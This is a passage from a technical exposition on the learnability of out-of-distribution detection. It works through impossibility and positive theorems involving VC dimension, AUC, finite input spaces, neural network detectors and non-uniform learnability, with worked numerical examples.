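Take $m$ points inside a single acceptance region. For each non-empty subset $A$ of them, let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $A$ and let $D_{out}$ put all its probability on one point outside $A$. As before, a successful learner's expected ID risk is at most $r_n$, and it accepts each of the other points with probability at most $r_n$. Compare the detector it returns with $A$ itself. The expected number of points on which the two disagree is at most

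$$|A|\,r_n + (m-|A|)\,r_n = m\,r_n.$$

The class must therefore contain, for every $A$, a detector that disagrees with $A$ on at most $m\,r_n$ of the $m$ points.

By Sauer's lemma, a class of finite VC dimension produces too few patterns on a large set of points to come close to every subset $A$. With $m = 100$ points and VC dimension 2, it produces at most $1 + 100 + 4{,}950 = 5{,}051$ patterns. Intervals reach this maximum, since 100 points in a row contain 5,050 runs of neighbouring points, and an interval may also miss them all. Each pattern is within 10 errors of about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ subsets, so all the patterns together cover at most about $10^{17}$ of the roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, or one in 13 trillion. For almost every $A$, then, no detector in the class comes within 10 errors of it, and no learner can guarantee an excess risk of 10% or less.

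We can push the same argument further by choosing $A$ at random, with a coin toss for each point. Any fixed pattern then disagrees with $A$ on about half of the points. The chance that it disagrees on at most a share $\tfrac12 - \eta$ of them is at most $e^{-2\eta^2 m}$, by a standard inequality of Hoeffding's. The class has at most $(m+1)^v$ patterns, so the chance that any of them does so well is at most

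$$(m+1)^v\, e^{-2\eta^2 m},$$

which tends to zero as $m$ grows, whatever $v$ and $\eta$ are. Some $A$ therefore defeats every detector in the class by almost half of the points, and $r_n$ can never be below one half.

That is the worst possible result for most classes. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin between accepting everything and rejecting everything has an alpha-risk of one half on every domain. If the class contains those two detectors, no learner has a better worst-case guarantee. A larger finite VC dimension does not change the limit, but the domains on which the learner fails have more points.

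For intervals, we can write down such domains without any random choice. Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on the 51 even numbers from 0 to 100, and let the OOD inputs all be the same one of the 50 odd numbers between them, which we call gaps. An interval that accepts $k$ of the ID points must also accept at least $k-1$ of the gaps, so its ID risk and the share of gaps it accepts add up to at least 50/51. Therefore, either the learner's expected ID risk is at least 0.49, or it accepts some gap with probability at least 0.49.

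### What finite VC dimension has to do with it

Finite VC dimension makes ordinary learning possible, which is why the theorem looked odd at first. Both facts come from Sauer's lemma, which limits how many patterns the detectors can produce on a set of points. In ordinary learning, this limit helps because a detector that fits a large labelled sample is unlikely to have done so by luck. On the separate space, it means that no detector matches most ways of dividing a set of points into ID and OOD, and the domain space contains all of these divisions.

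Fang and colleagues comment that the theorem "reveals the difficulty of OOD detection". It seems to reveal at least as much about the separate space. Disjointness is the only condition on the domains there, so an ID distribution may occupy any scattering of points, and the OOD inputs may lie in any of the gaps. If a designer knows that the ID support is always an interval and that the OOD inputs lie outside it, such scattered domains don't arise, and intervals are a good class.

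If a class can reject every input, the theorem shows that learning on the separate space requires either infinite VC dimension or a limit on the size of acceptance regions. It does not show that infinite VC dimension is enough. That option is little help with networks of a fixed size, so Fang and colleagues go on to consider input spaces with finitely many points, where every acceptance region is finite.

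### Detectors that accept only a few points

Acceptance regions can also be limited when the input space is infinite. Garov and Chaudhuri leave this possibility out when they summarise Theorem 5 as a result about hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension. This case shows how little "learnable" can mean. The derivation below starts from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Let the class contain every detector that accepts at most $k$ inputs, for some fixed $k$. For every input, the class contains a detector that rejects it. The VC dimension is $k$, because the class can label any $k$ points in every way, but no detector in it accepts $k+1$ points. The class lacks only arbitrarily large acceptance regions.

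Detection is learnable with this class on the separate space. The learner counts how often each input occurs in its sample and accepts the $k$ most frequent ones, breaking ties in any way. All these points lie in the ID support (with probability 1), and the OOD support lies elsewhere, so the OOD risk is zero. If $T$ is the accepted set, the alpha-risk is

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - D_{in}(T)\big),$$

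where $D_{in}(T)$ is the probability that an ID input falls in $T$. The best detector in the class takes the $k$ most probable inputs, so the learner only has to find a set that is nearly as probable.

Here finite VC dimension guarantees learnability, as it usually does. The sets of at most $k$ points have VC dimension $k$, so a large enough sample estimates all their probabilities at once to within any $\varepsilon$. The necessary sample size depends on $k$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the distribution. The learner chooses the set with the highest estimated probability, so that set's true probability is within $2\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. The excess risk shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{k/n}$ on every domain in the separate space, as uniform learnability requires.

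The resulting detector may still be useless. If $D_{in}$ is uniform over 1,000 points and $k = 10$, the best detector in the class rejects 99% of ID inputs. If $D_{in}$ is uniform on the interval $[0,1]$, every detector in the class rejects ID inputs with probability 1. The learner then has zero excess risk from its first sample, because no detector in the class does better.

A class can also be useful without being learnable. Intervals are not learnable on the separate space, but if the ID data fill $[0,1]$ and all OOD inputs are above 1.001, the smallest interval containing the sample quickly becomes an accurate detector as the sample grows.

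Limiting the size of acceptance regions does not always make detection learnable either. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers and each detector accepts a run of at most three consecutive numbers. If the ID inputs are 0 and 2 and the OOD inputs are all 1, this class fails as intervals did, because a detector that accepts both 0 and 2 must also accept 1. The $k$-point class avoids this problem because a detector can drop a point from its acceptance region without dropping the others.

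### Ranking instead of deciding

In practice, most detectors score each input and accept those above a threshold, so the failure might come from having to turn scores into decisions. Fang and colleagues address this possibility in the 2024 extension of their paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, by also measuring success with AUC. AUC is the chance that an ID input outscores an OOD input, and it requires no threshold.

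The learner now chooses a scoring function from a class $\mathcal{G}$. Detection is learnable under AUC if there is a learner, and a sequence $r_n$ tending to zero, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{AUC}(g) - \mathrm{AUC}(g_S)\Big] \le r_n$$

on every domain in the space, where $g_S$ is the function that the learner chooses from the sample $S$ and "sup" stands for the highest AUC that the class reaches or approaches.

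Dropping the threshold does not make the separate space learnable. Fang and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for AUC with these premises:

- For every input, some function in the class gives it a strictly lower score than every other input.
- The pairwise comparisons have a finite VC dimension $d$. Each scoring function $g$ gives a rule that labels an ordered pair $(x, x')$ as 1 if $g(x) > g(x')$ and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of these rules.
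- There are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs.

With $d = 2$ and natural logarithms, the last premise requires at least 249 inputs, so any continuous input space meets it. This result is Theorem 7 in the 2024 version. Theorem 5 keeps its number from the 2022 paper, but that paper's Theorems 6 and 7, on finite input spaces, are now Theorems 8 and 9, and its Theorem 8, on the compatibility condition, is now Theorem 11.

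The proof again counts patterns. There are $2^m - 2$ ways to divide $m$ inputs into a non-empty ID group and a non-empty OOD group. A scoring function has an AUC of 1 on such a division only if the ID group consists of its highest-scoring inputs, so one ranking can be perfect for at most $m-1$ divisions. Sauer's lemma, applied to the $m^2$ ordered pairs, limits the number of different rankings to $(em^2/d)^d$. The class therefore handles at most

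$$(m-1)\left(\frac{em^2}{d}\right)^{d}$$

divisions perfectly. For large $m$ this is less than $2^m - 2$, so on some division every function in the class has an AUC below 1.

For each OOD input in that division, the class contains a function that ranks it below everything else, which gives an AUC of 1 when that input is the only OOD one. A successful learner's AUC must therefore tend to 1 against each OOD input separately. Its AUC against all of them together is the average of these AUCs, so it must also tend to 1. But no function in the class has an AUC close to 1 on the whole division, because finitely many inputs allow only finitely many rankings.

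In a small example, functions score inputs on a line by their distance from a centre. The learner chooses where to place the centre and whether nearer inputs score higher or lower. Which of two inputs is nearer depends only on which side of their midpoint the centre lies, and the VC dimension of these comparisons is 2. Let the ID inputs be 0 and 2 with equal probability, and let the OOD inputs be either all 1 or all 3.

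If the OOD inputs are all 1, the learner can separate them from the ID inputs, 0 and 2, by placing the centre at 1 and scoring distant inputs higher. If they are all 3, it can place the centre at 0 and score near inputs higher. Each choice gives an AUC of 1 in its own case, but no function in the class is perfect in both. A function that scores near inputs higher would need 1 to be farther from the centre than both 0 and 2, which is impossible because 1 lies between them. A function that scores distant inputs higher would need 2 to be farther from the centre than both 1 and 3, which is impossible for the same reason. Every function therefore gets at least one of the four comparisons between an ID and an OOD input wrong, so its AUCs in the two cases average at most 0.75. Since the sample is the same in both cases, the learner's expected AUC is at least 0.25 below the best in at least one of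 them.

Switching from $\alpha$-risk to AUC removes one cause of failure. Under $\alpha$-risk, intervals failed even on the single pair of distributions with ID inputs at 0 and 1 and OOD inputs at 0.5, because the best interval depended on $\alpha$. Under AUC, detection is always learnable when only one pair of distributions is possible, because the designer can pick a scoring function whose AUC is as close to the best as she likes. Learning still fails under AUC when the supports are disjoint, but only because the learner doesn't know the OOD distribution.

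Success under AUC is still measured against the best function in the class. One example is the class of functions that give a score of 1 to at most $k$ inputs and 0 to all others. On an infinite input space, this class does not meet the first premise of the AUC theorem, because none of its functions can score one input strictly below all the rest. On disjoint supports, a function that gives a score of 1 to a set $T$ of ID inputs has an AUC of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D_{in}(T)$. A learner that gives a score of 1 to the $k$ most frequent inputs in the sample therefore succeeds here too. With 1,000 equally likely ID inputs and $k = 10$, its AUC is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

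## Finite input spaces, where a large enough class succeeds

If there are finitely many possible inputs, say $m$, the class of all detectors is also finite, with $2^m$ members, and it must contain the one the learner needs. Fang and colleagues prove that this class makes detection learnable on the separate space. They also prove that, under mild premises, almost no smaller class is enough.

Their Theorem 6 covers a finite input space with one ID class. As in Theorem 5, the class of detectors must contain, for each input, a detector that rejects it. It must also contain the detector that accepts everything. Under these conditions, detection is learnable on the separate space if and only if the class contains every detector except possibly the one that rejects everything. That detector isn't needed because every ID distribution gives some input positive probability, so a learner never has to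 reject every input.

The theorem depends on the premise that the class includes a detector that accepts everything. Fang and colleagues call this premise mild, and for neural networks it is. It makes the lowest possible ID risk zero on every domain, so a learner with a high ID risk always counts as failing. Without the premise, detection can be learnable with a much smaller class. For example, there are eight detectors on three inputs, but detection is learnable with just the four that accept at most one input, by the earlier argument about detectors that accept at most $k$ points.

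### Three possible inputs

Let the possible inputs be 1, 2 and 3, and let the class contain every detector except the one that accepts only 1. Suppose that every ID input is 1 and that the OOD inputs are either all 2 or all 3. The class has a perfect detector for each case, one that accepts 1 and 3 if the OOD inputs are all 2, and one that accepts 1 and 2 if they are all 3. But the learner sees only 1s in both cases. If it accepts 1, it must also accept 2 or 3, and whichever it accepts may be the OOD input.

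| Accepted inputs | ID risk | OOD risk if all OOD inputs are 2 | OOD risk if all OOD inputs are 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three detectors missing from the table reject 1 and accept something else, which is worse than accepting nothing. The risks in each row add up to at least 1, so at least one of the learner's three expected risks is 1/3 or more, whatever the sample size. A learner that picks one of the first three rows at random achieves exactly 1/3.

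If there are $m$ inputs and $D_{in}$ is uniform on a set $A$, then by the earlier counting argument, a learner with excess risk at most $r_n$ returns a detector that disagrees with $A$ on at most $m\,r_n$ inputs on average. If the class lacks the detector that accepts exactly $A$, every detector in it disagrees with $A$ on at least one input, so $r_n$ cannot fall below $1/m$.

The failure can be small if the class lacks only that one detector. Whenever the learner would have returned the missing detector, it can instead return one that differs from it on a single randomly chosen input. This adds at most $1/m$ to its ID risk and to its OOD risk. With 1,000 inputs, a class that lacks one of the $2^{1000}$ detectors is not learnable, but only because the excess risk cannot be guaranteed to fall below 0.001.

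VC dimension alone does not determine whether detection is learnable here. A lemma behind Theorem 5 rules out learning if the class can accept everything and its VC dimension is below $m-1$, so on three inputs such a class needs a VC dimension of at least 2. The class that lacks only "accept 1" and the class that lacks only "accept nothing" both have VC dimension 2, but detection is learnable only with the second.

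### Accepting exactly what was observed

To prove that the full class is enough, we need a learner that succeeds with it. The simplest one accepts the inputs in its sample and rejects all others. Its OOD risk is zero, as it was for the learner that accepted the $k$ most frequent inputs. Its ID risk is the probability that a new ID input is not in the sample, which statisticians call the missing mass.

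An input with probability $p_i$ is absent from $n$ draws with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)^n \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,e^{-np_i} \;\le\; \frac{m}{en}.$$

The last step holds because $p\,e^{-np}$ is largest at $p = 1/n$, where it equals $1/(en)$. For 1,000 inputs and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.037. It is the same for every ID distribution, as uniform learnability requires.

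The uniform distribution is far from the worst case. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, 10,000 draws leave a missing mass of less than 0.00005 on average. Now suppose one input has probability 0.9001 and each of the other 999 has probability 0.0001. Each rare input has about a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and the expected missing mass is 0.0367, almost exactly the bound. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), which uses the same quantity to analyse a method for evaluating generative models, notes that a bound proportional to $m/n$ is tight up to a constant factor.

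When the sample is much smaller than the input space, the bound $m/(en)$ exceeds 1, so it is useless. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) gives the bound $e^{-n/m}$ for sample sizes up to $m$. With 1,000 inputs and a sample of 100, this is 0.905, so the learner might reject about nine in ten ID inputs. These bounds apply to averages, whereas *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) gives a nearly optimal bound that holds with high probability and uses it to derive the sample size a given distribution requires.

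Fang and colleagues use the same learner but describe it as a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts an input if some observed input is closer than half the smallest distance between any two possible inputs. They bound the ID risk through the expected distance from a new input to the nearest observed one. This proves learnability, but the resulting bound is much weaker. For 1,000 evenly spaced inputs on a line, it drops below 1 only after about 19 million samples.

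No other learner could guarantee much with a far smaller sample. Choose half of the inputs at random, let $D_{in}$ be uniform on these, and let $D_{out}$ be uniform on the rest. The sample contains no clue about which unseen inputs are ID, and an unseen input is at least as likely to be OOD. The learner can therefore do no better on average than to reject it. Since $n$ samples cover at most $n$ of the $m/2$ ID inputs, the ID risk is then at least $1 - 2n/m$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, any learner's alpha-risk therefore averages at least

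$$\frac12 - \frac{n}{m}$$

over the random choice of ID inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 samples this is 0.4, and accepting exactly what was observed gives about 0.41.

These guarantees can be useful for small input spaces. A record of ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible values, so 10,000 familiar records are enough to keep the expected ID risk below 4%. A record of twenty answers has about a million possible values, and the same guarantee requires nearly ten million familiar records.

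### Several ID classes, and rankings

Theorem 7 extends the positive result to several ID classes. The detector now has two stages. A rule accepts or rejects each input, and a classifier then assigns accepted inputs to ID classes. Detection is learnable on the separate space if the input space is finite and the first stage can use every accept-or-reject rule, again with the possible exception of the one that rejects everything. Fang and colleagues also require that the loss for mistaking one ID class for another never exceed the loss for rejecting that input, which holds if every mistake has a loss of 1. The learner accepts exactly the inputs it has observed and trains the classifier on the labelled ID data as usual. Unlike Theorem 6, this theorem does not show that the first stage needs all those rules.

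Success under AUC takes fewer functions. AUC depends only on how inputs rank, not on a cutoff for accepting them, so one ranking can serve more than one ID set. In the 2024 extension, Fang and colleagues consider classes that can rank any given input strictly below all the others. For such a class on a finite input space, detection is learnable under AUC on the separate space if and only if the class contains, for each domain, a function with an AUC of 1. With three inputs, three rankings are enough: 1 above 2 above 3, 2 above 3 above 1, and 3 above 1 above 2. Together, these put each of the six possible ID sets at the top.

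### Which networks succeed

Theorem 10 applies these results to fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. An architecture fixes the number of layers and the width of each, and the hypothesis class contains every detector that some choice of weights produces. The detector may identify OOD inputs using an extra network output for "OOD" or a score computed from the network's outputs. The theorem covers the energy score from the experiment described earlier and the softmax score, which is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class.

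In each case, a suitable architecture makes detection learnable on the separate space if and only if the input space is finite. When the input space is finite, every larger architecture works too. The theorem assumes the same condition on the loss function as Theorem 7. The 2024 extension proves a similar result for AUC.

Every architecture fails on an infinite input space because networks of a fixed size meet the premises of Theorem 5, including finite VC dimension. A class of unlimited capacity does not always fix this, since Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection fails on real-valued inputs even when the class contains every detector.

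On a finite input space, a large enough network can realise every labelling. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any labelling of the $m$ inputs. The inputs are isolated points, so some continuous function has the desired output at each of them.

2. Some network approximates that function closely enough to label every input correctly. For softmax and energy scores, the desired outputs can lie safely on either side of the threshold, so a small error in the approximation doesn't change the decision.

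3. Different labellings may require different architectures, but there are only finitely many of them. A larger network can reproduce a smaller one by setting surplus weights to zero and passing values unchanged through surplus layers. One sufficiently large architecture therefore realises all the labellings, and Theorem 7 applies.

Fang and colleagues present Theorem 10 as theoretical support for softmax and energy methods, but the support is weak. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist and that a learner can find them by memorising the sample. It doesn't show that engineers will succeed with the procedure they use in practice, which is to train a network to tell ID classes apart and then set a threshold on its score. The theorem also allows one network to classify the inputs and another to supply the score, whereas the usual methods use the same network for both.

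### How large is large enough

Fang and colleagues conclude from Theorem 6 that "a large-capacity model is necessary" for learning when the only assumption about the distributions is that their supports are disjoint. They read Theorem 10 as showing that a larger network is more likely to make detection learnable, but the theorem contains no probabilities. With one ID class, detection isn't learnable until the network can realise every necessary labelling. Enlarging the network before that point may still reduce the excess risk.

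The sizes involved are also far beyond what engineers call a large model. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in 8-bit colour consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are $256^{3072}$ such images, or about $10^{7398}$. Because this input space is finite, Theorem 10 guarantees that a suitable architecture exists. But a network stored on a computer needs at least $m$ bits for its weights to realise all $2^m$ labellings. Here that means about $10^{7398}$ bits, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

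A looser guarantee would still require a very large class. To keep the excess risk to 10%, the class must contain, for every possible ID set, a detector that makes at most $m/10$ errors, by the counting argument used earlier for finite VC dimension. A single detector can meet that limit for at most about $2^{0.47m}$ of the $2^m$ sets, so the class needs at least about $2^{0.53m}$ detectors. The number of bits in the weights must therefore still be more than half the number of possible images.

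The worst case on the separate space is therefore as bad for any network that could be built as for a class of fixed VC dimension on an infinite input space. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can produce at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ different detectors. The same counting argument shows that no learner using this network can guarantee an excess risk noticeably below one half; the difference would first appear after thousands of decimal places.

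The sample would have to be just as enormous. The learner that accepts exactly what it has observed needs about $5 \times 10^{7398}$ images for an ID risk bound of 10%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of this size. A detector that accepted only those would reject practically every new photograph, even those from the same source. Another learner might do much better on natural photographs, but its guarantee over the whole separate space would be no better than one half, because $n/m$ is practically zero.

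These numbers are so extreme because the separate space doesn't require similar images to be classified alike. For example, when a photograph of a cat is ID, a copy with one pixel changed is ID in some domains and OOD in others. A learner that has seen only the original must be able to handle both cases. Theorem 6 shows that a learner needs a very large class to handle every domain in the separate space. If a designer can rule out some of these domains, a much smaller class may be enough.

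## Why allowing every detector still fails on continuous inputs

The class of all detectors satisfies the compatibility condition on the separate space, so it always contains the right detector. That is enough for learning on a finite input space but not on continuous inputs, where no finite sample is enough to identify that detector.

Theorem 2 of Garov and Chaudhuri states that, for inputs consisting of one or more real numbers, detection on the separate space is not uniformly learnable, even when any set of inputs may serve as an acceptance region. It is not learnable in a weaker, non-uniform sense either. A non-uniform learner receives the accuracy $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$, then draws as many ID samples as it needs. It must stop with probability 1 and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a detector with excess risk at most $\varepsilon$. It may stop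 after a thousand samples on one domain and a billion on another, with no limit that holds across all domains.

### Gaps too narrow to see

On a finite input space, a learner could accept only the inputs it has seen. But if the ID data are uniform on $[0,1]$, a new input almost never equals an old one, so this learner would reject almost every new input. A useful learner has to accept some of the space between its samples, and OOD data may lie there.

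Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ except for a gap of width $g$ around some point $y$, and let every OOD input equal $y$. The supports are disjoint however small $g$ is. To reject $y$, the learner has to detect the gap, but random samples also leave gaps where the distribution has none. If $n = 1{,}000$ samples come uniformly from all of $[0,1]$, neighbouring points are 0.001 apart on average, and the widest spacing is typically about $(\ln n)/n$, or 0.007. About 50 spacings are wider than 0.003, so a true gap of that width is hard to distinguish from chance spacings.

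A cautious learner might reject every spacing wider than some threshold $w$. If there is no true gap, the share of ID inputs that it wrongly rejects is about

$$(1+nw)\,e^{-nw}.$$

With 1,000 samples and $w = 0.003$, this is 20%. Protecting against gaps as narrow as 0.001 raises it to 74%. With 10,000 samples, the same protection brings it down to 0.05%, but a gap of 0.0001 is then as hard to guard against as a gap of 0.001 was with 1,000. On a finite grid of inputs, this problem would end once the learner could resolve single grid points. The separate space on the real line has no narrowest gap, so for every sample size there are domains whose gap is too narrow to detect.

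### The proof

The appendix to the same paper uses this to prove that no learner keeps its expected $\alpha$-risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every domain in the separate space, even if it is given $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the bound is 0.25. The proof below differs from the published one only in how it constructs the gap.

1. Train the learner on the uniform distribution over $[0,1]$. It stops with probability 1, so for any small $\delta$ there is a number $M$ such that it stops within $M$ samples with probability at least $1-\delta$.

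2. Cut a gap of width $g$ around a point $y$, and let every OOD input be $y$. We can sample from the new ID distribution by drawing from $[0,1]$ and redrawing any point that falls in the gap. The first $M$ draws all miss the gap with probability at least $1-Mg$. If $g$ is at most $\delta/M$, the learner therefore returns the same detector as it would have without the gap, except with probability at most $2\delta$.

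3. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the learner accepts $y$ when there is no gap. With the gap, it still accepts $y$ with probability at least $q(y) - 2\delta$.

4. Suppose the learner's expected alpha-risk is at most $\lambda$ on every domain. Its OOD mistakes alone contribute at least $\alpha(q(y)-2\delta)$, and $\delta$ can be as small as we like, so $q(y) \le \lambda/\alpha$ for every $y$.

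5. The average of $q(y)$ over the interval is the share of $[0,1]$ that the learner accepts on average. When there is no gap, the learner's expected ID risk is therefore at least $1-\lambda/\alpha$.

6. The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, with every OOD input at 2, is also a domain in the separate space. On this domain the alpha-risk is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$, and it is at most $\lambda$ by assumption. Rearranging gives $\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$.

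Theorem 2 follows by contradiction. If a non-uniform learner existed, then with $\varepsilon = \delta = \alpha(1-\alpha)/3$ its expected alpha-risk would be at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ on every domain, which is below the bound.

The argument works even if the learner decides when to stop, because we choose the gap after its stopping rule on the uniform distribution has determined $M$. Suppose the learner stops within a million samples 99% of the time. A gap of width $10^{-8}$ then has at most a 1% chance of affecting the first million draws.

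We can strengthen the bound by counting both kinds of mistake on the same domain. Let $a$ be the share of $[0,1]$ that the learner accepts on average when there is no gap. A tiny gap barely changes this, so the learner's expected ID risk is still close to $1-a$. Since $q(y)$ averages $a$, some $y$ has $q(y) \ge a$. With a sufficiently narrow gap around that $y$, the expected alpha-risk is as close as we like to at least

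$$(1-\alpha)(1-a) + \alpha a \;\ge\; \min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

A learner that knows $\alpha$ can achieve $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ without any data, by accepting or rejecting everything. So using the sample cannot improve a learner's worst-case guarantee. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction can be modified to use only distributions with densities, so the theorem does not depend on placing the OOD data at a single point. For example, the OOD data could be uniform on the middle half of the gap. In higher dimensions, the interval can lie along a line.

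Their explanation, that infinitely many domains are consistent with any finite sample, does not fully explain the failure, because the same is true of many learnable problems. For example, infinitely many intervals are consistent with any finite set of labelled points, but a learner can still find a good one because the intervals that remain plausible give mostly the same labels. Here the plausible domains have almost the same ID data but differ at $y$, where all the OOD inputs may be.

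Here, a learner with a complete description of $D_{in}$ could solve the problem by accepting exactly the inputs in the ID support, unlike in Theorem 5 of Fang and colleagues.

### Three promises a learner can make

Uniform and non-uniform learnability both require a way to tell when the learner has enough data. Under uniform learnability, the designer knows the necessary sample size in advance, while under non-uniform learnability, the learner can detect during training that its sample is large enough. Pointwise consistency requires only that the expected risk on each fixed domain tends to its minimum as the sample grows, so the designer and the learner may never know how close it is.

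Each guarantee implies the next. A uniform learner is also a non-uniform one, because it can stop at its fixed sample size. A non-uniform learner becomes pointwise consistent if we run it at increasingly strict settings of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and always use the strictest run that has finished.

When the inputs are whole numbers, a learner can meet the non-uniform promise but not the uniform one. If the class contains every detector and the learner again accepts exactly the inputs in its sample, its OOD risk is zero and its ID risk tends to zero on each domain. But no single rate of convergence covers all domains, because an ID distribution may be spread over any number of inputs. The earlier lower bound of $\tfrac12 - n/m$ now holds for every $m$, so no sample size is enough for all domains.

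The learner can nevertheless find out when to stop. It draws a fresh batch of ID inputs and measures the share that its detector rejects. If that share is well below $\varepsilon$, it stops; otherwise, it doubles its sample and tries again. Larger batches at later stages keep the total probability of stopping too early below $\delta$. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable on the whole numbers.

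This is an instance of Proposition 1, a general result in the same paper. A procedure yields a non-uniform learner if its ID risk tends to zero on each domain and, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a sample size beyond which its OOD risk is at most $\varepsilon$ on every domain. The conditions differ because the learner can use ID data to measure its ID risk but has no data for measuring its OOD risk, so it needs a guarantee about OOD risk beforehand. On the real line, Theorem 2 implies that no procedure meets both conditions.

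### Accepting shrinking balls around the samples

Disjoint supports do make pointwise consistency possible in any finite number of dimensions. The learner accepts every input within a distance $r_n$ of some sample point, so its acceptance region is a union of balls. The radius must tend to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, but slowly enough that $n r_n^d$ tends to infinity, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, $r_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$ works. This rule is the Devroye–Wise estimator, which Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed in 1980 to estimate a support and detect abnormal behaviour.

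To see why the OOD risk tends to zero, let $K$ be the ID support. It is a closed set, so any point outside it is some positive distance away. All the samples lie in $K$ (with probability 1), so the learner can accept an OOD input only if that input is within $r_n$ of $K$. Hence

$$R_{out} \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim D_{out}}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x, K) \le r_n\big].$$

Because the supports are disjoint, an OOD input is at a positive distance from $K$ with probability 1, so the right-hand side tends to zero as $r_n$ does.

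The ID risk tends to zero by the missing-mass argument used for finite input spaces. Take a box that contains all but a share $\eta$ of the ID data, and cut it into $N$ cells of diameter at most $r_n$. One sample in a cell is enough for the learner to accept the whole cell. The cells therefore play the role of the finitely many inputs, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_{in} \;\le\; \eta + \frac{N}{en}.$$

The number of cells grows in proportion to $r_n^{-d}$, so $N/n$ tends to zero under the condition on the radius. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, the ID risk tends to zero too. Neither half of the argument involves $\alpha$.

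This guarantee requires both conditions on the radius. If the radius stayed at 0.01, the learner would never reject an OOD point 0.005 away from a stretch of ID data. If the radius were $1/n$, it would shrink too fast. With ID data uniform on $[0,1]$, there would be a probability of about $e^{-2}$ that a typical ID input had no sample within $1/n$ of it, so the learner would keep rejecting about 13.5% of ID inputs however many samples it drew.

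The invisible gap shows that pointwise consistency is a weak guarantee. With $r_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the learner always rejects the OOD point in the middle of a gap of width $g$ once the radius is below $g/2$, which requires more than $4/g^2$ samples. That is 40,000 samples for a gap of 0.01, 4 million for 0.001 and 400 million for 0.0001. Until the sample size is close to this threshold, the learner almost always accepts the OOD point, so its OOD risk is close to 1. A different radius would change these numbers, but by Theorem 2 no choice of radius lets the learner reliably tell when it has passed the threshold.

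The two results are compatible. The learner does well on each domain once it has enough samples, but no single sample size is enough for every domain.

| Possible inputs, with every detector allowed | Uniform learnability | Non-uniform learnability | Pointwise consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real numbers | No | No | Yes |

Pointwise consistency requires more than non-overlapping densities. In the earlier example of an unknown OOD point inside an interval filled with ID data, even an infinite sample contains no information about which point to reject. Disjoint supports rule this out by requiring a gap in the ID data around the point, and a large enough sample reveals any such gap.

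### Another meaning of "non-uniform"

Ben-David and colleagues use the term "non-uniform" differently in their work on positive-only learning. They let the sample size depend on the target concept (the set that determines the true labels), but that size must suffice for every input distribution. The learner does not have to recognise when it has enough samples. Garov and Chaudhuri let the sample size depend on the ID distribution as well, but require the learner to determine when to stop. Neither guarantee implies the other.

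One example is a class that Ben-David and colleagues use for a different purpose. Each detector in it accepts 1, 2 and every whole number from some $a \ge 3$ upwards. Suppose every ID input is 1. A learner that must stop has to settle on a value of $a$, but the OOD inputs may all equal some larger number, which the chosen detector accepts. So no learner restricted to this class can meet the guarantee that requires stopping.

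If the sample size may instead depend on the target, the learner can set $a$, after $n$ samples, to the smaller of $n$ and the smallest observed number above 2, but never below 3. Once $n$ exceeds the true $a$, the learner accepts no OOD inputs and misses only ID numbers below its choice of $a$. With probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, these missed numbers have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The necessary sample size thus depends on the true $a$ but not on the distribution.

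The class of all sets of whole numbers gives the opposite result. A learner that tests itself on fresh ID data succeeds there, as described above, but no learner can meet the guarantee of Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose one did, and put a target in group $k$ if $k$ samples are enough to learn it with $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/8$. By the bound $\tfrac12 - n/m$, group $k$ cannot shatter any set of $4k+2$ numbers. Now divide the whole numbers into blocks, with $4k+2$ numbers in the $k$-th block, and from each block take a subset that group $k$ does not produce. The union of these subsets is a target that belongs to no group, which contradicts the guarantee that every target belongs to one.

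Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, consistency, non-uniform learning and uniform learning remain distinct for classes of VC dimension 1 when the learner must return a detector from the class. One such class allows consistency but not non-uniform learning, and another allows non-uniform but not uniform learning.

### A conjecture about finite VC dimension

Fang and colleagues leave open which combinations of hypothesis class and domain space make detection learnable. In an appendix, they conjecture that with any class that is agnostically learnable from labelled data, OOD detection is learnable on a domain space if and only if the compatibility condition holds. For detectors with two labels, agnostic learnability means finite VC dimension. The conjecture is consistent with Theorem 5, where the class has finite VC dimension and compatibility fails.

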